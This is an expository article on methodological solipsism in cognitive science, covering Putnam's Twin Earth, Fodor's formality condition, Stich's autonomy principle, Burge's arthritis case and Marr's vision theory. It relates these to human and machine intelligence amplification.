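# Methodological solipsism in cognitive science and its bearing on ideas of intelligence amplification

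## What do "methodological solipsism" and "intelligence amplification" mean?

Methodological solipsism is the policy, in psychology, of classifying mental states such as beliefs, wishes and pains without presupposing that anything exists except the person who has them. It belongs mainly to the cognitive science of the 1970s and early 1980s, when many psychologists, linguists and computer scientists modelled the mind as a computer working on internal symbols. Philosophers have argued about the policy ever since.

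Intelligence amplification means increasing the ability to solve problems. The phrase covers both help for human thinkers, from better schooling to better software, and a machine that improves its own design. It comes from a different literature than methodological solipsism, and people who write about amplification seldom mention solipsism. The two subjects are connected by the view that a thinker's thoughts and abilities all lie within one skull or one machine.

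### Mental states and how to sort them

Most cognitive scientists hold that thinking involves mental representation, in which something in the thinker stands for something else, roughly as a map stands for a town. The content of a representation is what it is about, or how it represents things to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of the belief that water is a liquid at room temperature. Its content is that a certain substance has a certain property under certain conditions, and the belief is true if the world is that way. Philosophers deliberately use "content" as a vague term, close to "meaning".

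In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980, reprinted in John Haugeland's anthology *Mind Design*), the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that a psychologist needs both the content of a state of mind and the person's relation to that content to identify the state. Thinking that Marvin is melancholy differs in content from thinking that Sam is, and it differs from hoping, doubting or pretending that Marvin is melancholy in the person's relation to the same content.

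Using both, a psychologist can say when two people are in the same state. If John and Mary both believe that water flows, they are in the same type of state, much as two readers can own the same novel. Philosophers also use a stricter sense of sameness, sameness of token, in which Mary's belief is hers and nobody else could have it, just as her copy of the novel is not John's. A science of the mind needs types because its laws must cover more than one person on one occasion. The dispute over methodological solipsism is therefore about which differences between two people should count when a psychologist decides whether they are in the same type of state. A methodological solipsist counts only differences in the people themselves.

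Some states fit this policy easily. A headache presupposes only the person who has it. Jealousy is harder to fit, because if Anna is jealous of Ben, Ben must exist, and if she is jealous of Ben's regard for Clara, Clara must exist too. Hilary Putnam, who gave the example of jealousy, called states that presuppose only their owner "narrow" and states that also presuppose something outside the owner "wide". Knowing and seeing are wide as well, since nobody can know what is false or see what is not there.

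The idea of an exact duplicate gives a handy test. A penny's shape is an intrinsic property, one that does not depend on the penny's surroundings, and any perfect copy of the penny would have the same shape. Being in someone's pocket is not intrinsic, because a perfect copy could be lying in the street. In the same way, an exact duplicate of Anna would share all her narrow states, but if the duplicate lived where there was no Ben, she could not be jealous of him. (Philosophers have found "intrinsic" surprisingly hard to define with precision, though the rough idea is enough to follow most of the argument.)

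A psychologist who keeps to narrow states must therefore either drop jealousy or rebuild it. Putnam (1975) observed in *The meaning of 'meaning'* that the rebuilt version would have to allow a person to be jealous of her own hallucinations. Such a state is an odd thing to call jealousy, but it may still be worth studying, because Anna's suspicion, her sleeplessness and her habit of reading other people's messages might all continue unchanged if Ben were a figment. For Putnam, the rebuilding is worthwhile only if narrow states have a fair degree of causal closure, meaning that they mostly bring about one another and the person's behaviour, so that a psychologist can state laws about them without mentioning the world. He thought they did not, and cited "three centuries of failure" in the psychology that had assumed it. He offered this as his opinion, and a reader who thinks psychology failed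 for other reasons may disagree.

### Where the name came from

Plain solipsism is the doctrine that only oneself exists. Methodological solipsism does not imply this, because a psychologist can leave the external world out of her descriptions of the mind while still believing that it exists. *Methodological solipsism reconsidered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1985), a paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, describes computational psychology as "methodological, not ontological, solipsism", where "ontological" means concerning what exists.

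The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term in a different sense in his 1928 book, usually known as the *Aufbau*. He wanted to show how to define all the concepts of science, step by step, from very few starting points. In the version he worked out most fully, these are one person's experiences, each taken whole as a slice of the stream of consciousness, and a single relation, remembering one experience as similar to another. From these Carnap meant to construct physical objects, then other people's minds, and then cultural things such as a society's religion.

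Carnap started there, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, because of the order in which people come to know things. They learn about a neighbour's anger from a voice and a face, and they learn about voices and faces from their own sensations. He thus adopted the form of solipsism but not its thesis. He did not even assume that the experiences came labelled as "mine", because on his account the self and other people both appear only later in the construction. He also allowed other starting points. For stating the laws of physics conveniently, he recommended a physical basis, such as subatomic particles and their relations in space and time. His methodological solipsism was a choice within the theory of knowledge and included no advice to psychologists about how to classify beliefs.

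In 1975 Putnam gave the phrase a new use, as a name for the assumption that a genuine psychological state never requires anyone or anything to exist apart from the person who is in it. He found this assumption explicit in Descartes and implicit in nearly all later philosophical psychology. Its traditional form also required that it be logically possible for a mind without a body to be in the state. Cognitive scientists have generally dropped that requirement and count the brain as internal to the subject. Putnam described the assumption in order to attack it, and his best-known argument against it relies on Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where people just like those on Earth use the word "water" for a different liquid.

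Five years later, Fodor accepted the label and defended as a research strategy what Putnam had presented as a mistake. He argued that if thinking is computation, then mental processes can respond only to the form of the symbols in the head, not to whether those symbols are true or what they refer to. He called this requirement the formality condition and said it amounts to a sort of methodological solipsism. Fodor's sense of the term is the one that matters in cognitive science.

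One near neighbour causes confusion. Methodological individualism, in economics and sociology, is the rule that explanations of social events should run through the actions and attitudes of individual people. It places no limit on how to describe those attitudes. An economist who explains a bank run by saying that each depositor feared for the bank's solvency has obeyed the rule, yet fearing for a particular bank is as wide a state as being jealous of Ben. (Fodor added to the muddle in 1987 by using "individualism" for a third idea, that psychologists should sort mental states by their power to cause things.)

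### Three claims about the individual

In *How to Situate Cognition* (2005), the philosophers Robert Wilson and Andy Clark, who reject methodological solipsism, describe the outlook that went with it and prevailed by the end of the 1970s. Researchers set aside the world beyond the individual when they classified mental states, and they also took thinking to happen inside the head, between perception and action. Those are separate ideas, and a third often accompanies them, about who or what intelligence belongs to, so it helps to name each one.

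*Individualism about content* is the claim that what is inside a person fixes what that person thinks. Its denial is externalism.

*Individualism about process* is the claim that thinking takes place wholly inside the individual. The opposing view, the extended mind thesis, is that a notebook or a device can literally be part of someone's thinking.

*Individualism about ability* is the claim that intelligence belongs to an individual, and that one can measure it apart from tools, culture and company.

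Someone can reject individualism about content without placing thoughts outside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with an example from Donald Davidson. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, and an identical patch caused by a lamp would be something else, but the sunburn is still on the skin. The entry uses the example to correct Putnam's slogan that meanings are not "in the head", on the grounds that his argument supports a conclusion about how to classify mental states and leaves their location open. The entry also calls externalism about content and the extended mind thesis logically independent, and Jutronić (2024), in *How is Content Externalism Characterized by Vehicle Externalists*, reports that they are usually described this way.

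A simple example shows that the three claims are distinct. A clerk calculates in her head the cost of 36 tickets at 48 dollars each. Her thought is about dollars, and arguably nobody could think about dollars if no one had ever issued any. If so, individualism about content is false in her case. But every step of the calculation still took place in her head, and an examiner can still time her and rank her against other clerks.

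Suppose the clerk now has a longer sum and a sheet of paper. On the traditional account, she reads the figures, does all the calculating on symbols in her brain, and writes down the results. Wilson and Clark, who discuss this kind of long multiplication, would treat the marks on the page as part of the calculation itself. Someone who agrees with them has given up individualism about process, but may still believe that the clerk's own intelligence is whatever she can do without the paper.

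Such a person may even keep individualism about content. Bartlett argues that the extended mind thesis does not refute internalism, the view that content depends only on what is internal, and that it appears to because most internalists themselves have accepted a bad definition of their view. The two views might fit together because, if the sheet of paper is part of the clerk's mind, "inside" need not mean "under the skin", and the contents of her thoughts could depend only on her brain and her paper.

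A critic can also reject the claim about ability while accepting the others. Suppose that the clerk's thoughts and calculating are entirely internal, and that she has to do the sum in Roman numerals without converting them. She becomes much slower, although her brain is the same. The critic will conclude that her skill was partly a fit between her and a notation that other people invented and taught her. A defender will reply that the notation is now hers, because she learned it and carries it with her. They can disagree about this while agreeing on what her thoughts are about and where they happen.

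The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an argument for narrow content with an example about strength. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth cannot budge, but nobody concludes that the astronaut is stronger, because comparing strength requires putting both people in the same place. The example applies at least as well to intelligence, and it makes individualism about ability look like common sense. If people are compared under the same conditions, whatever difference remains belongs to them. The philosopher Tyler Burge's answer to the argument also applies to intelligence. Scientists usually identify the powers of a thing relative to its normal environment. An organ is a heart because its job is to pump blood in a body, and a similar organ whose job was to pump waste would be a different kind of organ, even if a surgeon could swap the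 two. If human thinkers normally have language, writing and other people around them, a test that removes these may, like a test of strength on the Moon, measure people outside their normal environment.

### Two senses of amplification

The older sense of intelligence amplification concerns people. W. Ross Ashby published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956, and Douglas Engelbart published a report on augmenting human intellect in 1962. Both works appear in *Intelligence augmentation*, an online reading list begun in the 1990s. The list also includes memory, early education, genetic change and drugs as possible means, with the caveat that drugs "don't seem to work (yet)".

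Of these means, schooling, or a drug if one worked, would raise unassisted performance, which is what a person can do without tools. A calculator raises assisted performance, which is what the person can do while using it. A tool can raise assisted performance while leaving unassisted performance unchanged or even lowering it. Which of the two deserves the name "intelligence" depends on what one thinks of individualism about ability. By the standard applied to the astronaut on the Moon, the calculator changes the person's circumstances but not their ability.

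In its newer sense, the phrase concerns machines. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, or improve itself, and that the improved version could do the same again. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence produced this way. Its supposed result is superintelligence, which is intelligence far beyond that of the most intelligent human.

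Amplifying a machine's intelligence differs from amplifying a person's more than the shared phrase suggests. When an engineer uses a calculator, one can take the calculator away and test the engineer alone. A machine that improves itself is both the user and the thing being improved, so somebody has to decide what counts as part of the machine. The program surely does. It is less clear whether the computers it runs on do, or the databases it consults, or the laboratories and people it relies on to find out whether its last idea worked. If those are outside the machine but do much of the problem-solving, then a gain in problem-solving power may not be a gain in anything the machine has on its own.

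In a passage that Fodor quotes, William James complained in 1890 that an old psychology treated the soul as "a detached existent, sufficient unto itself". The question is whether the idea of a self-improving machine, or any talk of "more intelligence", assumes a mind of that sort.

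## Why did Fodor hold that psychology should leave the world out?

Fodor published his argument in a 1980 special issue of Behavioral and Brain Sciences on the foundations of cognitive science, with commentaries from philosophers and computer scientists. He defended two conclusions, and a reader can accept either without the other. The first is that psychologists who want to explain behaviour should describe thoughts without regard to whether they are true or what they refer to. The second is that a psychology that considers truth and reference, though reasonable in principle, will never become a practical science.

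Fodor saw himself as joining an old dispute. When Shakespeare's Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, is he in the same mental state he would be in if the dagger were real? Philosophers in the tradition of Descartes tend to say yes, because a person's experiences and beliefs might have been just as they are in a very different world. Naturalists, among whom Fodor counted John Dewey and the psychologist James Gibson, say no, because they see psychology as a branch of biology that has to study an organism in its surroundings. Fodor sided with Descartes, but he wanted a better reason than that a real dagger and a hallucinated one would look alike to Macbeth. He thought the comparison between minds and computers supplied one.

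### From symbols to shapes

Fodor began with the representational theory of mind, which he thought most cognitive psychologists already held. According to this theory, to have a thought is to stand in some relation to an internal representation, and reasoning and remembering are operations on such representations. Fodor offered the theory only as a working hypothesis, because research based on it had gone well and he saw no plausible alternative.

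The computational theory of mind is stronger because it adds that the operations apply to representations in virtue of their form. A clerk could work this way with cards written in a language she cannot read. Under her instructions, when one card has two strings of marks with a squiggle between them, and another has the first string with a cross in front of it, she copies out the second string. If the squiggle means "or" and the cross means "not", she will draw valid conclusions without knowing it. A computer works in the same way, and according to the computational theory, so does a mind.

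This restriction to form is the formality condition. Fodor defined "formal" mostly by exclusion. An operation is formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Rotating a mental image would qualify, even though an image has no grammar. He admitted that he could not complete the list of excluded properties and that the notion would have to stay "intuitive and metaphoric". *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) quotes a 2005 passage in which he still placed the condition "at the very heart" of the classical account of cognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, that account was the orthodoxy for many years but has more recently come under pressure from rivals.

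In *States' rights*, two commentators, Block and Bromberger, asked why Fodor's list included meaning, since his arguments concerned only truth and reference. Fodor replied that he had known meaning would get him into trouble. He hoped to do without it as a separate item by combining a representation's role in inference with a theory of truth and reference, but conceded that he had no argument that this would work.

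If the formality condition holds, two thoughts can differ in content only if their representations differ in form. When Peter thinks that Sam is silly and later that Sally is depressed, there must be differently shaped symbols in his head. Block and Bromberger doubted this too. Suppose the inner language, like English, has a single word "bank". A mind could apply one set of procedures to the word in conversations about cheques and another in conversations about fishing, so that one form had two contents and two sets of effects. Fodor answered, as they had predicted, that he would count these as two forms. He called this gerrymandering, and said that scientists always individuate theoretical entities in whatever way their theories require. Block and Bromberger had already objected that the claim becomes nearly trivial if any internal difference in effects counts as a difference in form, and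 they seem to be right. But their objection does not refute the solipsism, because the difference between the two "banks" is still inside the head.

### A computer that dreams

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Fodor used it as a rough model of the mind, with the tape as working memory. To represent the senses, he added "oracles", devices that occasionally write symbols on the tape. What an oracle writes depends only on the light, sound or other energy that reaches it. Suppose a demon replaces the oracle with a typewriter and types exactly the symbols the oracle would have written. The machine carries on as before, because its next step depends on the shapes of the symbols and not on whether they are true. Fodor therefore gets from the formality condition to methodological solipsism without assuming anything about what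 people can tell by introspection.

Fodor illustrated his view with a program that the computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote in the early 1970s. The program seemed to inhabit a small world of geometric blocks. It could arrange the blocks on request, report where they were and where they had been, plan how to reach a new arrangement, and discuss all this in something close to English. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had set up the machine's memory so that its data were what they would have been if there had been blocks to perceive and move. Fodor called the program "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". All its beliefs were false, he wrote, and their falsity did not affect its operation at all.

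One might object that the program had no beliefs at all, and Fodor's next example lends support to that objection. Someone asks a machine which National League pitcher had won the most games since Dizzy Dean, and it types out that Robin Roberts won 28. A programmer may read this as a statement about Roberts, but the computation does not depend on that reading, and the machine has not referred to anyone. Fodor aimed the example at artificial intelligence researchers who claimed to study how language relates to the world. He argued that their work could not explain that relation because it treated thought as formal operations on symbols.

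The blocks program shows that a system can run on form alone, with nothing outside it for its symbols to refer to. But such a system may need a lot of help from its designer. Winograd could keep the program's simulated world coherent because he knew how blocks behave, and because a world of a few solid shapes is small enough to simulate. The program does not show whether people are systems of this kind.

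The computer scientist Eugene Charniak thought that they are, and tried to reassure Fodor. He imagined a television camera connected to a program that can name a pencil, and then to a better program that can drive through Boston traffic. If someone secretly replaced the camera's signals with fake ones, the program would run just as before. Charniak concluded that a theory of how thoughts connect to the world would have no empirical consequences of its own, because the formal theory would already have predicted everything the machine does. This goes too far, because even if the formal theory predicts each turn of the steering wheel, explaining why the car reaches the other side of Boston undamaged requires mentioning that the camera was pointed at the road.

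### Oedipus and the girl next door

Fodor supported this view of how psychologists should study people by examining how they explain ordinary actions. Philosophers distinguish two readings of a sentence such as "John wants to meet the girl next door." On the opaque reading, the words "the girl next door" convey how John himself thinks of her. On the transparent reading, they only pick out which girl it is, and John may think of her quite differently. The opaque reading lets us predict a good deal, for instance that John will say he wants to meet the girl next door and will probably call on his neighbour. We can predict almost nothing from the transparent reading, because John may believe that the girl he longs to meet lives in Latvia.

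In the classic example, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, so in the transparent sense he wanted to marry his mother. But he courted her because he thought of her as Jocasta. Fodor observed that if he had thought of her as "my Mum", he would have behaved as he does towards the end of the play. Only his way of representing her differs between the two cases, so a theory of why he acts must mention how he represents her.

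Fodor used this point to argue for the formality condition. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus. A psychologist who classified beliefs purely by what they refer to would have to treat a belief about one as a belief about the other, and so could not explain why someone might act on one belief and not the other. Classifying beliefs by form allows the psychologist to distinguish them, provided that different ways of thinking about a thing correspond to differently shaped symbols. Fodor considered this proviso plausible but did not claim to have proved it.

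The examples show that reference alone will not explain behaviour, but it may still be useful, since a psychologist might want to know both how Oedipus thought of Jocasta and who she was. Fodor replied to this kind of worry in a footnote, using an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. When Elizabeth is rude to Darcy, she insults the man she will eventually marry. A theory of what goes on in her mind should explain the rudeness, but nobody should expect it to explain the act under the description "insulting her future husband". Fodor bet that behaviour is systematic when described in terms close to the agent's own. The bet is reasonable, and much of the later argument over methodological solipsism is about whether it is right.

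Fodor would have liked to say that two people share a belief, in the ordinary opaque sense, whenever they are related in the same way to symbols of the same form, but he admitted that this is not quite true. If Sam thinks "I'm ill" and Misha, looking at Sam, thinks "he's ill", most people would say that they believe the same thing, even though the inner sentences differ. If Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", the inner sentences match, but each is thinking about himself, so one thought could be true and the other false. Even if their heads were identical in every respect, each would still be thinking about himself.

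Fodor used both ways of counting beliefs, the ordinary way to keep track of who is ill and the formal way to explain why Sam and Misha behave alike, since each may go to bed and send for a doctor. But he proposed "largely to ignore" the difference and to use the formal way from then on. This is a bigger concession than his tone suggests, because it means that the states in his psychology are not exactly beliefs as people ordinarily count them.

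He also suspected that the formality condition is more than good policy, and that no mental process could possibly violate it. People often argue for this by saying that nobody can step outside their own representations to compare them with the world. Fodor rejected that argument, because people may find out whether a belief is true by comparing it with their other beliefs and looking for the best explanation. He preferred to compare two instructions:

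- If it is raining, take an umbrella.
- If you believe that it is raining, take an umbrella.

The instruction to act on what is true differs from the instruction to act on what one believes. A person who wrongly believes that it is raining obeys the first by leaving the umbrella at home and the second by taking it. But nobody could try to follow the two instructions in different ways, because once a person has done everything possible to find out whether it is raining, all that remains is to act. Fodor compared an instruction to act on the truth regardless of belief with the advice to buy low and sell high. He called the argument a sketch. It gives good reason to think that a thinker at any one moment can only go by what she believes. It is less informative about how she came to believe it or how she will find out that she was wrong, and a naturalist would want to insist on those matters.

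### Salt, pencils and the rest of science

So far nothing rules out a second science, alongside the formal one, that would study how thoughts get connected to things, and Fodor agreed that in principle there is room for both. His objection was practical. A science needs laws, so a science of thoughts about salt would need a law connecting those thoughts with salt, and the law would have to describe salt in terms that can appear in laws. "What Granny likes with her herring" may pick out salt, but there are no laws about what Granny likes with her herring. Fodor thought that even "salt" would not do. "NaCl" would do, but chemists had to discover that salt is NaCl.

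Fodor argued that because people can think about anything, a psychology of how thoughts relate to their objects would have to wait for every other science to finish. Naturalistic psychologists, he wrote, "will inherit the Earth, but only after everybody else is finished with it". The linguist Leonard Bloomfield had made a similar point about the meanings of words in 1933. He wrote that chemistry lets a linguist define "salt", but that no science yet precisely defines "love" or "hate". One version of Fodor's argument uses Putnam's Twin Earth example, but he took care to give another that does not depend on what anyone thinks of that example.

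Fodor found evidence for his pessimism in the behaviourist psychology of the preceding decades. Behaviourists said that experimenters must describe stimuli in physical terms, but they rarely did so outside a few carefully limited experiments. Suppose that pencils reliably cause English speakers to say "pencil". Turning this into a law would require a physical description that fits pencils and nothing else. No such description exists, and Fodor did not expect one in the next three hundred years. In practice the behaviourists called the stimulus "a pencil", and so only restated the common knowledge that "pencil" refers to pencils.

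If this reasoning were sound, however, it would rule out a good deal of biology. A moth's colouring is camouflage only if it matches the bark on which the moth rests and hides the moth from birds that would eat it, so the description of the moth includes its relation to its surroundings. By Fodor's argument, biologists should have waited to study camouflage until chemistry and physics had fully described the bark and the birds. Yet they have already learned a great deal about camouflage, predators and parasites using their own terms.

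A defender of Fodor can answer that a moth interacts with few things, while a person can think about quarks, Cincinnati and next Tuesday. A complete theory of reference might therefore need a description of everything, which biologists never needed. This answer seems fair, but it saves only part of the argument, because it still allows a psychology of particular relations between people and their surroundings, such as how they judge distances or recognise faces. Fodor himself made an exception for psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with measurable stimuli, and he gave no reason to think it must be the only one. His argument also depends on the premise that a causal explanation must describe things by their lawful and necessary properties, and he wrote of that requirement that "Heaven knows it's hard to say what that means".

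### Stich and the replica

Two years before Fodor's paper, Stephen Stich's *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978) defended a similar policy without assuming that the mind is a computer. Stich called it the principle of psychological autonomy. It turns the test of the exact duplicate into a rule that psychologists may explain behaviour only by properties that a person would share with an atom-for-atom replica. This excludes the person's history and surroundings, except where they have affected the person's present physical state.

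Stich argued that the difference between knowing and believing, or between remembering and seeming to remember, does not affect behaviour and so has no place in explaining it. Suppose Jones believes that there is no greatest prime number and so writes this in an examination. If the teacher who told him this had only been guessing, Jones would not have known it, but he would have written the same answer. Similarly, someone who watched the Watergate hearings on television remembers them. A replica of that person built years later cannot remember them, since it was not there, but it will seem to remember them and will describe them in the same words. Stich reported that he had yet to find a psychologist who did not think the principle obviously true. Years later, in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011 reprint), he admitted that he had offered little support for it because it had seemed so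 obvious.

The weak point of the replica argument is its assumption that the replica behaves identically. If a woman and her replica each walk into a bank and ask for fifty dollars from "my account", their words and movements match. But the woman is withdrawing her own money, while the replica, which has never opened an account, is trying to withdraw somebody else's. Whether they do the same thing therefore depends on how their behaviour is described. The principle of autonomy is convincing for psychologists who want to explain words and movements, but for those who want to explain transactions, it assumes what it should prove unless they also accept Fodor's bet about which descriptions of behaviour matter.

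Stich and Fodor drew different conclusions. Stich assumed that if one belief is true and another false, they cannot be the same belief. He believed, correctly, that he had tasted a bottle of Château d'Yquem 1962. A new replica of him would believe that it had tasted the wine too, and would be wrong. Or suppose someone froze him, stored him in Iceland for a century or two and thawed him out unchanged. He would still believe that it was the twentieth century and that there were strawberry farms nearby, but these once-true beliefs would now be false, even though nothing inside him had changed. If psychologists may appeal only to what replicas share, they may not appeal to beliefs like these, and Stich thought the same reasoning ruled out most beliefs about oneself, about where and when one is, and about other people.

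Fodor could reply that the original and the replica share something belief-like, a state with the same form. Stich doubted that this state should be called a belief, because a state that is neither true nor false, and is not about anything, does not seem to represent the world at all. But he also granted that ordinary usage is loose. If Jones and Smith each believe "I will win the next presidential election", it is equally natural to say that they have the same belief and that they have different ones.

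In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich went further and argued that scientific psychology should give up content altogether. Psychologists would keep the symbols and rules but stop asking what the symbols are about. Borrowing a phrase from Fodor, he described the cognitive psychology of the day as "a kind of logical syntax (only psychologized)". On this view, a psychologist may assign a sentence-like structure to brain states when their causal relations mirror the formal relations among sentences.

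The case of Mrs T gave Stich another reason. Born in 1880, she was deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still answer that McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether assassinated people die, or whether she herself was dead. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich recalls arguing that people would no longer say she believed McKinley was assassinated, because they credit others with beliefs partly by how far the others' whole stock of beliefs resembles their own. A standard that varies with the observer seemed to him unfit for science. A purely syntactic theory can describe Mrs T's case more easily, as one in which an old symbol still produces an old answer.

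Stich's proposal requires Fodor to explain why psychological laws should mention content at all if mental processes respond only to form. Devitt (1991) calls this "Stich's puzzle" in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*. In 1980 Fodor answered that content and form run in parallel, "plus or minus a bit", so psychologists can use content to describe a process that works by form. The thoughts of Sam and Misha are among the exceptions that "a bit" allows for, as are Stich's thoughts about wine and strawberries.

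Egan (1989) replied to Stich that content-based theories readily explain a large class of regularities in behaviour that seem to lie beyond any purely syntactic theory. She might have in mind cases such as people leaving a building when they smell smoke, hear an alarm or read an urgent notice. The simplest description of what these people have in common is that they all came to believe there was a fire. In *Replies to Critics* Stich withdrew the claim that content has no role in scientific psychology. He wrote that he had naively assumed all serious psychology would gradually turn into computational theories, which had not happened. Research on biases in judgement and on how children come to understand other minds was flourishing, and it referred heavily to beliefs and desires. He left open whether those researchers use the everyday notion of content or a related technical one.

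### What Fodor did not claim

Fodor accepted that thoughts can refer to things in the world. At the end of his paper he insisted that Roberts did win 28 games, that he himself knew it, and that some relation between him and Roberts made it possible for him to think about Roberts. He doubted only that there would ever be a science of that relation. His policy therefore does not require full-strength individualism about content. He had already granted that, as people ordinarily count beliefs, Sam and Misha believe different things when each thinks "I'm ill". So to defeat him, a critic has to show that explaining what people do depends on the world, not just that what they think about does.

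Fodor also left it unclear where the thinker ends. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield, in another commentary, imagined Tom, who wants to wave. Tom could want this even if he had no hands, as long as he believed he had them. He could presumably also want it without motor nerves, and have visual experiences without eyes. The boundary keeps moving inward until only neurons are left, and Woodfield thought that only a prior commitment to physicalism stops it there. The formality condition does not stop the boundary from moving outward. Marks on paper have shapes just as symbols in a brain do, so a calculation that a clerk does partly on paper could be formal from beginning to end. Fodor assumed, without arguing for it, that the tape in his model is inside the head.

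Fodor had no theory of intelligence. He remarked that many of the capacities of Winograd's program "seem impressively intelligent", but he did not discuss what makes one thinker more able than another, or how an ability might grow. The formality condition applies equally to good and bad reasoners. A psychologist who follows Fodor's policy ignores where John's information came from when she explains why he rang his neighbour's bell, but she need not suppose that John could have managed without that information. Even the Turing machine in Fodor's model depends on its oracles for information about its surroundings.

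## Does what a thought is about depend on the world and on other people?

Fodor's policy lets a psychologist ignore what a thought is about. Putnam had already argued that a psychologist could not work out what a thought is about by looking only inside the thinker, because two people can be identical internally and still think about different things.

### Water, aluminium and elms

Putnam aimed his 1975 argument at two assumptions about word meaning. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, which he understood as a narrow state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "rabbit", for example, is the set of all rabbits. Together, the two assumptions imply that if two people are in the same narrow state, their words are true of the same things.

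Twin Earth is a counterexample. It is very much like Earth, and everyone here may have a double there. But the liquid in its lakes and taps, which tastes like water and quenches thirst, has a different chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ. Suppose it is 1750, when no chemist on either planet knows the composition of the local liquid. Oscar, on Earth, and his double have the same feelings, the same inner monologue and matching beliefs about what each calls "water". Putnam then argued as follows:

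- Oscar and his double are in the same narrow psychological state.
- Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and not of XYZ, while his double's is true of XYZ and not of H2O.
- Therefore a speaker's narrow state does not determine what the speaker's words are true of.

The human body is mostly water, so Oscar's double could not be an exact copy of him. Putnam had other examples without this flaw. In one, aluminium and molybdenum trade places on Twin Earth, and so do their names, so people there cook in molybdenum pans that they call "aluminium".

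The other premise is more open to dispute. One could say that in 1750 "water" was true of both H2O and XYZ, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam answered that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means to include whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and that finding out what qualifies may take centuries. On this view, an Englishman of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. Putnam's answer seems right for words that people use as names of natural kinds, though it rests on a judgement about usage that some philosophers do not share.

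Putnam also gave an everyday example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong. He could use the word because other people can recognise the trees, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, only a few people can test whether a ring is really gold, and everyone else relies on them when using the word "gold". Putnam compared many words to a steamship, which needs a crew, and thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone.

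### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's argument was about words, but philosophers soon applied it to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, but his double, who has never encountered water or heard of it, seems to have no beliefs about it.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued directly about beliefs, without imagining another planet. He described a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that stiff joints are a symptom. Segal, in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, calls this man Alf. Alf also comes to believe that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Alf accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

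Burge then imagined Alf living the same life, up to his visit to the doctor, in a slightly different society. His body, his pains and the words he hears are all the same. But doctors and dictionaries there use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. The argument runs:

- In the actual case, Alf believes falsely that he has arthritis in his thigh.
- In the imagined case, neither Alf's word "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means arthritis, so he has no beliefs about arthritis. What he does believe about his thigh may well be true.
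- Alf's body and experiences, considered apart from his society, are the same in both cases.
- Therefore what a person believes depends partly on how other people use words.

Burge's case adds to Putnam's because the natural world is the same in both versions and only the community differs. It also applies far more widely, since Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts, which aren't defined by a hidden chemical structure. And it rules out a reply that Putnam's case leaves open, that Oscar and his double have the same thought and it merely connects with a different liquid on each planet. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's collected papers, *Foundations of Mind*, credits him with showing that the thoughts themselves differ.

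Segal, who holds that all content is narrow, thinks it odd to say that Alf has the concept of arthritis when he does not know that it is a disease of the joints. On his view, Alf has a concept of his own, for which English has no word, and wrongly believes that "arthritis" expresses it. But this makes Alf's reaction to the doctor hard to understand. If he had meant something of his own by the word, he could have replied that in his sense he did have arthritis in his thigh. Instead he accepted that he had been wrong about his leg. Another objection is that Alf's mistake may be an ordinary error about a disease, like thinking that malaria comes from bad air, in which case the two societies might share a concept and disagree about the facts. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks that both internalists and externalists have claimed far too much for the example.

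### Cracks, shadows and Marr's theory of vision

Fodor could accept most of this and still hold that a science of the mind doesn't need wide content. In 1986 Burge replied that one of the most admired theories in cognitive science uses it.

That theory was David Marr's account of vision. The eye receives a flat pattern of light that countless arrangements of objects could produce. Marr asked which general facts about the world would let a visual system settle on one arrangement. To judge depth, for example, the system must match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. Marr assumed that each point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and that surfaces are mostly smooth, so distance usually changes gradually. A process that relies on these assumptions works well among rocks, trees and faces but would often go wrong in a world of swirling flakes.

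Burge argued that Marr identified visual states by what normally causes them in the environment to which vision is adapted. Suppose a person has a visual state that normally results from thin shadows and only occasionally from small cracks of the same size. According to Burge, the state represents shadows, so when a crack causes it, the person misperceives the crack. He argued that the same state in an exact duplicate of the person would represent cracks if the duplicate lived in a world where the optics were different and cracks normally caused it.

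Segal answered in 1989 that Marr's theory gives no reason to treat the two people differently. Neither can tell cracks from shadows by sight, so the simplest description is that in both people the state represents any thin dark mark of that size. Egan's more radical reply, *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* (1991), held that Marr identified a visual process by the mathematical function it computes. To find edges, for instance, the system blurs the image slightly and marks the places where brightness changes most steeply. A process that did this would compute the same function in any world. On her view, talk of edges and shadows explains how the computation helps an animal to see, but plays no part in identifying the computation.

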